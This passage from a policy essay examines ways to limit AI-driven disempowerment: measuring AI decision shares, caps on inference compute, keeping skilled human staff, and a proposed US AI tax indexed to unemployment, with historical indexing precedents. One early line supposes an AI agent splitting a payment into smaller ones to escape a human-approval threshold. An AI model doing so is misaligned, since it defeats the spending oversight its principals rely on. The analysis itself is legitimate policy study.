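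The share of major decisions made mainly by AI is the measure closest to what people worry about, but someone has to define "major" and "mainly". For example, a board might choose between three takeover targets that an AI system had picked from 500. The directors would make the final decision, but the AI would already have ruled out 497 options. An auditor could check how often the board considers an option that the AI did not suggest. That is harder to fake than the directors' sign-off, though a company could add a few weak alternatives for show.

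Unsupervised spending is the easiest to measure because payments leave records. A government could require banks to label payments that AI agents start, and require a person to approve any above, say, $10,000. An agent could avoid the rule by splitting a $10,010 payment into 11 payments of $910. People use the same trick with cash in the United States, where banks must report transactions above $10,000 and splitting them up to avoid a report is a crime. Advance approval is a bigger loophole, because a manager who gives an agent a yearly budget of $5 million has technically authorised everything it buys.

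### Caps on running models

Limits on inference, the running of trained models, began as a way to fix training cutoffs. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), describes a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much computing to answer. Existing techniques often stopped helping well before that point, but Ord expected them to improve quickly. He also thinks adding inference to the training total would cause serious problems.

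*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers watch for cases where running a model takes more computing than training it did. Processing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so a model would pass that point after processing three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A popular model might pass it through ordinary use if the provider counted all customers together, but hardly any single customer would use a model that much. To tell whether the use was ordinary, the provider would have to look into what the computing was for.

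Other proposals limit processing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a limit of 10¹⁹ operations per second from Miotti and colleagues, and one of 10²⁰ from Anthony Aguirre. Reaching those limits would take roughly 10,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, respectively, running at full speed. Satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 of these chips but may miss smaller sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building limits into the chips themselves, but acknowledges that users could get round them by splitting a large job into small ones.

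Speed limits like these could restrain a single enormous AI system, but not the 10,000 employers. If a decision takes 10,000 tokens on a model that uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, it requires 7.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, at two operations per weight for each token. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would need about 1.5 seconds to make the 200,000 decisions that the employers hand over in a year. If each decision needed 100 times as many tokens and the chips ran at a tenth of their full speed, the cluster would still finish in 25 minutes.

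Unlike a tax, a cap on all the inference in a country would not need to be set above the break-even rate, because customers would bid up the price of AI until demand matched the permitted amount, as companies do with EU emissions permits. But customers with the most valuable uses would outbid the rest, and using AI for important decisions is valuable and takes little computing, so students would lose access to chatbots long before banks stopped using AI to decide on loans. The government would also have to keep lowering the cap as models became more efficient.

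### Keeping people who can take the work back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way to restore it. By that definition, the share of decisions AI makes matters less than whether people could take them back. A bank that lets AI decide 95 percent of its loans but keeps 30 experienced loan officers could return those decisions to people within a few years. A bank where AI decides 60 percent and inexperienced staff approve the rest on the AI's advice might find it harder.

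There is probably a threshold here, similar to the demolition of Britain's coal plants. While a bank still has some skilled staff, they can train others. Once the last of them leaves, the bank has to hire from competitors, and if every bank has made the same choice, there may be nobody to hire.

A regulator could therefore require large lenders to have people decide a small, randomly chosen share of loans without AI. If a bank makes 100,000 loan decisions a year, a 5 percent share would be 5,000 decisions. At two hours each, these would take 10,000 hours, or the work of about six full-time staff. The bank might cheat by letting those staff consult AI, so inspectors would have to watch some of them work. The right share is unknown and would depend on how long it takes to train a loan officer, but the cost is small enough that a regulator could set the share generously. Comparing the staff's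 decisions with the AI's would also show where the AI was going wrong.

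## Rates that adjust themselves: the unemployment-linked AI tax bill and its precedents

Nobody yet knows what share of loans a bank should leave to people, or how high a tax on AI should be. When legislators can't find the right number in advance, they can pass a rule for changing it. Many governments tie pensions to prices, for example, so payments rise every year without a new vote. Such indexing can make a fixed parameter part of a balancing loop, and Meadows ranked the strength of balancing loops several places above parameters. In August 2026 three members of the House of Representatives proposed a tax on AI whose rate would rise with unemployment.

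### Switzerland's carbon levy

Switzerland has charged a levy on carbon dioxide from heating fuels since 2008, starting at 12 francs a tonne. The government sets emission targets, and the levy goes up if the country misses them. For 2018, the rules set a rate of 96 francs if emissions in 2016 exceeded 73 percent of their 1990 level, and 120 francs if they exceeded 76 percent. Emissions were between the two thresholds, so the levy rose from 84 francs to 96.

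This rule has all the parts that an indexed number needs: a measured quantity (emissions), a target (73 percent), a response (higher rates), a delay (two years) and a limit (120 francs under Swiss law). It also has people who can suspend or rewrite it, namely parliament and the voters, who can force a referendum on a new law.

In June 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised the limit on the carbon levy to 210 francs per tonne of CO2. The levy still rose to 120 francs the following January, because emissions in 2020 were 31 percent below their 1990 level, short of the 33 percent target. That increase was automatic under the existing rule, so it didn't need the majority that raising the limit did. Returning about two thirds of the money to residents and businesses probably also made the increase easier to accept.

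The levy has been at its limit ever since, and a revised law that took effect in 2025 left the limit at 120 francs. Like any indexed rate that has reached its limit, the levy is now effectively fixed and cannot rise if the country misses another target.

### The House bill

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 6 August, and it went to two committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. According to PRIA's summary, also titled *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the tax rate would depend on U-4, an unemployment measure that includes some people who have given up looking for work. The tax would start at the higher of 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of AI revenue, and would stay at that rate until U-4 rose above 5 percent.

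Most companies would pay the tax, which people call a token tax, on their revenue. The token calculation gives the higher bill only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times what it earns from AI. That could happen to a company that gives its chatbot away. If it processed $10 billion worth of tokens and earned $5 billion from AI, its bill would be $200 million based on tokens, compared with $150 million based on revenue.

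The bill would also tax companies that run freely available models on their own computers if they use them to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This would be hard to enforce. A company that dismissed 50 people after installing a model would look liable, but one that left 50 vacancies unfilled could say it needed fewer staff for other reasons.

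All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and non-profits to hire people. The jobs would be in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure, and would offer at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and paid family leave. PRIA adds that a human has to perform the main duties of each job.

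In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar called a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" and said that Americans want to contribute. Another argument for jobs over cash, which Casar doesn't make, is that workers can strike. A child-care strike leaves parents with nobody to look after their children, while people who live on a government payment have no work to withhold. Public jobs would therefore preserve a little of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose. But the people who held them would have a reason to want AI companies' sales to grow, because those sales would pay their wages.

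### What the tax could pay for

The table below uses an invented schedule, not the bill's own, in which the tax on revenue rises by one percentage point for each point that U-4 rises above 5%. It assumes taxable AI revenue of $200 billion a year, a labour force of 171 million and a cost of $70,000 per public job, including benefits and materials.

| U-4 | Tax rate | Revenue | Jobs the tax would fund | Jobs needed to bring U-4 back to 5% | Tax rate that would fund them all |
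|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | $6 billion | 86,000 | none | – |
| 8% | 6% | $12 billion | 171,000 | 5.1 million | 180% |
| 10% | 8% | $16 billion | 229,000 | 8.6 million | 300% |
| 20% | 18% | $36 billion | 514,000 | 25.7 million | 900% |

On these assumptions, the tax would fund jobs for about one in 30 of the extra unemployed people when U-4 is 8 percent, and one in 50 when it is 20 percent. The schedule would have to be far steeper to do much better.

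Casar answers that AI revenue "would grow as unemployment grows". If so, the tax would raise four times as much if both its rate and AI revenue doubled. With $2 trillion of AI revenue, a 30 percent rate would be needed to bring U-4 back from 10 percent to 5, and a 90 percent rate to bring it back from 20 percent to 5.

However, AI's low price limits how fast the revenue can grow. If an employer replaces a worker paid $60,000 with AI that costs 3 percent of that wage, roughly the share found on METR's tasks, the AI company earns $1,800 and a 3 percent tax collects $54. A tax could collect at most $58,200 from this replacement, because above that the employer would go back to the worker. Even at that maximum, the tax on one replacement can't quite pay for another job at the same wage, so the programme would have to rely on revenue from uses of AI that replace nobody.

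The programme would also weaken its own funding. People it hired would count as employed, so U-4 would fall, and the tax rate with it. If the programme brought U-4 down from 8 percent to 5, the rate in the table would fall from 6 percent to 3, halving the revenue while the jobs still needed funding. Congress could avoid this by counting the programme's workers as unemployed when it sets the rate, or by building up a reserve in the trust fund.

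The government would also need more of the money for other spending, because high unemployment would reduce its revenue from taxes on labour. Ramzanali notes that these taxes provide about three quarters of federal revenue, and Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* suggests that unemployment of 20 percent could reduce revenue from employment by around a fifth. With federal revenue a little above $5 trillion a year, the loss would be roughly $800 billion, compared with the $36 billion raised by the tax in the table.

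A rival Senate bill from Mark Kelly deals better with delay. The House bill's tax would start a year after enactment, and the new agency would then have to collect the money and hold a competition for grants before anyone was hired. Kelly's bill would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid later through new taxes on AI use, excess AI profits and digital advertising, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks. Spending on these benefits would rise as soon as more people claimed them, without any change in a tax rate.

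### Whether a rising rate would deter layoffs

Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should "slow down job loss" as well as fund jobs. The Tax Policy Center objects that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money. They would conflict at rates near the point where AI costs as much as a person, but the House bill's starting rates are far below that on most tasks. Even the 18 percent rate in the table would make a person cheaper than AI only where AI's pre-tax cost was more than 85 percent of the person's. To double the price of AI by the time U-4 reached 10 percent, the rate would have to rise by more than 19 points for each point that U-4 rose.

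A rate that depends on national unemployment has a further weakness as a deterrent, because an employer's layoffs barely affect its own tax bill. Dismissing 100 people adds about 0.00006 percentage points to U-4, so even an employer who expected the tax to become punishing would have no reason to hold back alone. Tying the rate to each firm's own layoffs, as American unemployment insurance does, would avoid this problem but might discourage hiring.

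The tax is also badly timed to deter layoffs, because the rate rises only after people have lost their jobs. By then, employers have paid for the software and lost experienced staff, so a tax high enough to have prevented the layoffs might be too low to get them to rehire.

The stronger arguments for the bill are therefore its revenue and its low cost if the feared unemployment never comes. The computer scientist Serena Booth, quoted by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, says the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses. This is broadly right, and it is an advantage over a high fixed tax, which would cost the same whether or not AI displaced any workers. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that two Brookings economists, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, would prefer to tax income from capital more heavily in general. That would not require deciding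 which profits came from AI or which job losses it had caused.

### People missing from the unemployment rate

The headline unemployment rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. U-4 adds discouraged workers, who have looked in the past year but stopped because they think there are no jobs for them. The Tax Foundation put headline unemployment at 4.4 percent in early 2026. U-4 usually runs 0.2 or 0.3 points higher, so it would have been close to 4.7 percent, just below the level at which the tax would start to rise. Goldman Sachs researchers cited by Transformer expect AI to add half a point to unemployment during the transition. That would raise U-4 to about 5.2 percent and increase the tax only slightly.

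A much larger displacement might not move the tax rate either. Suppose AI eliminated five million jobs when U-4 was 4.7 percent, or about eight million people. If all five million kept looking for work, U-4 would rise to 7.6 percent. If they all found worse-paid jobs, it would stay at 4.7 percent. If they all retired early, went back to college or stayed at home to care for relatives, it would be 4.8 percent, and the tax would stay at its lowest rate.

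U-4 stops counting even discouraged workers once they have gone a year without looking for work. The tax could therefore rise after a wave of layoffs and then fall again even if none of the laid-off workers had found a job. Over a long period, the unemployment rate can miss a large fall in the share of people working or looking for work. Among American men aged 25 to 54, that share fell from about 97 percent in 1955 to about 89 percent in 2024, yet headline unemployment was around 4 percent in both years.

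The unemployment rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The pandemic pushed it to 14.8 percent in April 2020, and the bill would have raised the tax on AI companies then too. That would have helped fund jobs, but it would not have been evidence that AI had taken any. In Senate testimony, the economist Palagashvili cited several studies that find little change in total employment from generative AI so far, and a Federal Reserve analysis that finds its labour-market effects concentrated in some places. A national average responds weakly to concentrated losses. If a tenth of the workforce were in exposed occupations and unemployment among them rose by 10 points, the national rate would rise by only one point.

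Other bills use different triggers. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Brian Schatz for an automatic government response if unemployment stays above 5.5 percent for two quarters. The wait would prevent a response to a single bad month but add half a year to the delay. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would instead trigger extra unemployment benefits when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a point above its recent low, so a rise from 4.2 to 4.7 percent would be enough. This trigger works well for catching a recession early but poorly for catching gradual disempowerment. If unemployment rose slowly, the recent low would rise with it, just as a compute cutoff defined by the largest training run rises and stops covering models that are still dangerous.

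The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better measure for an AI tax than the unemployment rate, because it stays lower when people who lose their jobs stop looking for work. It would still miss people who moved to worse jobs. Labour's share of GDP would reflect those moves, but statisticians revise that figure for years. A law could set the tax using the employment rate and correct it later using labour's share.

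### Pressure on the measurement

When payments depend on a statistic, somebody has a reason to manipulate it. Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index in 2007 and for years published inflation figures far below independent estimates. This saved it money on bonds whose payments rose with official inflation, without any change to the formula in the bonds.

The United States has had milder problems with its labor statistics. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and that October a government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting the data needed to calculate that month's unemployment rate. Neither event shows that anyone altered the figures. But if a tax on some of the country's richest companies were linked to the unemployment rate, a great deal of money would depend on how the bureau defines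 unemployment, and its commissioner would be easier to blame. The House bill would give the bureau $20 million a year for five years to study AI's effects on work, which might improve the data but would not protect the staff who produce it.

PRIA also reports that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. This power could be useful in a war, for example, if the government needed AI companies to expand quickly. But unemployment of 20 percent would also be an extraordinary national emergency. The companies could argue that the tax was making unemployment worse, and the government could suspend the tax in the situation the bill's sponsors wrote it for.

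### When a formula overshoots

A badly designed index can do harm even if everybody follows it. In 1972 Congress tied Social Security pensions to prices, starting in 1975. A new pension was, roughly, a percentage of the retiree's past pay. The law raised that percentage with inflation, although inflation was already raising people's pay. If prices and wages both rose by 10 percent, a new pension would eventually go up by

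1.10 × 1.10 − 1 = 21 percent

about twice the rise in prices. A typical earner's pension at 65 went from about a third of previous pay in 1970 to about half in 1980, partly because of this mistake and partly because Congress had also voted for large increases.

Congress corrected the formula in December 1977 by basing pensions on past earnings adjusted for wage growth. It protected people who had already retired and applied the less generous rule to those born from 1917 onwards. Some of them campaigned for years because their pensions were smaller than those of slightly older people, but Congress refused to change the rule. The mistake lasted five years and was fairly easy to fix, because its worst costs were still to come and few of the people who would lose from the correction were already collecting a pension.

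Indexing can also create a reinforcing loop if the amount it adjusts affects the index it is tied to. Under a 1975 agreement between employers and unions, Italian workers received a fixed sum every three months for each point the cost of living had risen. The system was called the *scala mobile*, or escalator. Higher prices led to higher wages, which raised firms' costs and therefore prices.

The strength of this loop depended on what else rose with prices. Suppose wages are 60 percent of firms' costs and imported materials are the other 40 percent. If wages follow prices fully, a 1 percent rise in prices adds 0.6 percent to costs, so the loop gain is 0.6. An oil shock that initially raised prices by 4 percent would eventually raise them by 10 percent in total. But if the central bank also let the currency fall as fast as prices rose, imports would become more expensive too and the gain would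 be 1. Prices would then rise by another 4 percent every three months, or about 17 percent a year, for as long as the arrangement lasted.

Economists disagreed about what caused Italian inflation, which reached 21 percent in 1980. Franco Modigliani and Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa argued in the late 1970s that indexing wages so completely left the government to choose between inflation and unemployment. Others put more weight on oil prices and the falling lira. Belgium also indexed wages but kept its currency close to the German mark, and its inflation was below 7 percent in 1980, which supports the second view. Indexing probably did much to sustain Italian inflation, but only because currency policy allowed it.

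The government of Bettino Craxi limited the payments by decree in February 1984. Opponents forced a referendum in June 1985, and 54 percent of voters voted to keep the limit. Inflation fell from about 11 percent in 1984 to below 5 percent in 1987, partly because oil prices collapsed. In July 1992, during a financial crisis, the government, employers and unions agreed to abolish what remained of the *scala mobile*.

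The House bill is unlikely to set off a spiral like Italy's, since its starting rates would hardly affect unemployment. The risk would be greater at high rates, because a tax that made useful AI much more expensive could push struggling firms to lay off more people, which would raise the tax again.

### When a formula starts to hurt

Sweden designed its public pension in the 1990s to stay solvent without further votes. Every year officials calculate

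balance ratio = (value of future contributions + reserve funds) ÷ pensions owed

If the ratio falls below 1, pensions grow more slowly than wages, or shrink, until the system is back in balance. All the main parties supported the reform, partly because it would spare them from voting for cuts.

The 2008 financial crisis reduced the value of the reserve funds and pushed the ratio to about 0.967. Pensions would have fallen by about 4.5 percent in 2010, an election year. In 2009 parliament changed the formula to use a three-year average of the reserve funds' value, which raised the ratio to 0.983 and reduced the cut to 3 percent. The government also lowered pensioners' taxes. The averaging moved part of the loss into later years, and pensions fell by another 4.3 percent in 2011 before they began to recover.

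Swedish politicians rewrote the formula the first time it was about to hurt a large group of voters, but they did not switch it off. Pensioners still took real cuts in two successive years, which few parliaments would have voted for directly.

The American federal minimum wage shows what happens when a rate isn't indexed to prices. It has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009, and by 2025 inflation had reduced its value by about a third. Opponents of a minimum wage didn't have to vote for a cut, since blocking an increase had the same effect. Voters in Washington state indexed their minimum wage to prices in 1998, and about 20 states have since done something similar, so their minimum wages keep up with prices even when legislators are deadlocked.

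### Who has to act to stop it

Politicians can still override an index, but the side that wants to stop the adjustment has to win a vote. Social Security's annual increase has survived since 1975 with only a six-month postponement in 1983, because ending it would take money from tens of millions of people who vote and would notice at once. Italy's wage escalator also had many beneficiaries, but its costs fell on employers and on a government that could blame it for inflation, and most voters came to agree with them. Alaska's legislators stopped following the state's dividend formula when they needed the money for other services.

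The House bill would tax a few rich, well-organised companies and give most of the benefit to unemployed people, who tend to vote less. In the table, the programme would have only 86,000 workers with U-4 at 5 percent, too few to defend it alone, but parents and grant recipients would also have reason to support it. If half of the workers each looked after five children, around 215,000 children would depend on the programme, and their parents would notice if it closed. The cities, schools and non-profits that received grants would have staff and lobbyists to defend it. Spreading the first jobs across many districts would therefore do more to protect the tax than setting a steeper schedule.

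This kind of protection works only while politicians fear losing votes. If citizens' political influence is shrinking, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, an index has the advantage that people can adopt it while they still have influence, and then don't have to win the same argument every year. But it cannot last long under a government that no longer needs their support, because voters could no longer punish a repeal.

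Legislators could at least have any Treasury suspension of the tax expire after, say, 90 days unless both chambers voted to renew it. The tax would then return if Congress were deadlocked. Repeal would be harder to guard against, because Congress can change taxes through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and no law it passes now can take that power away from a later Congress.
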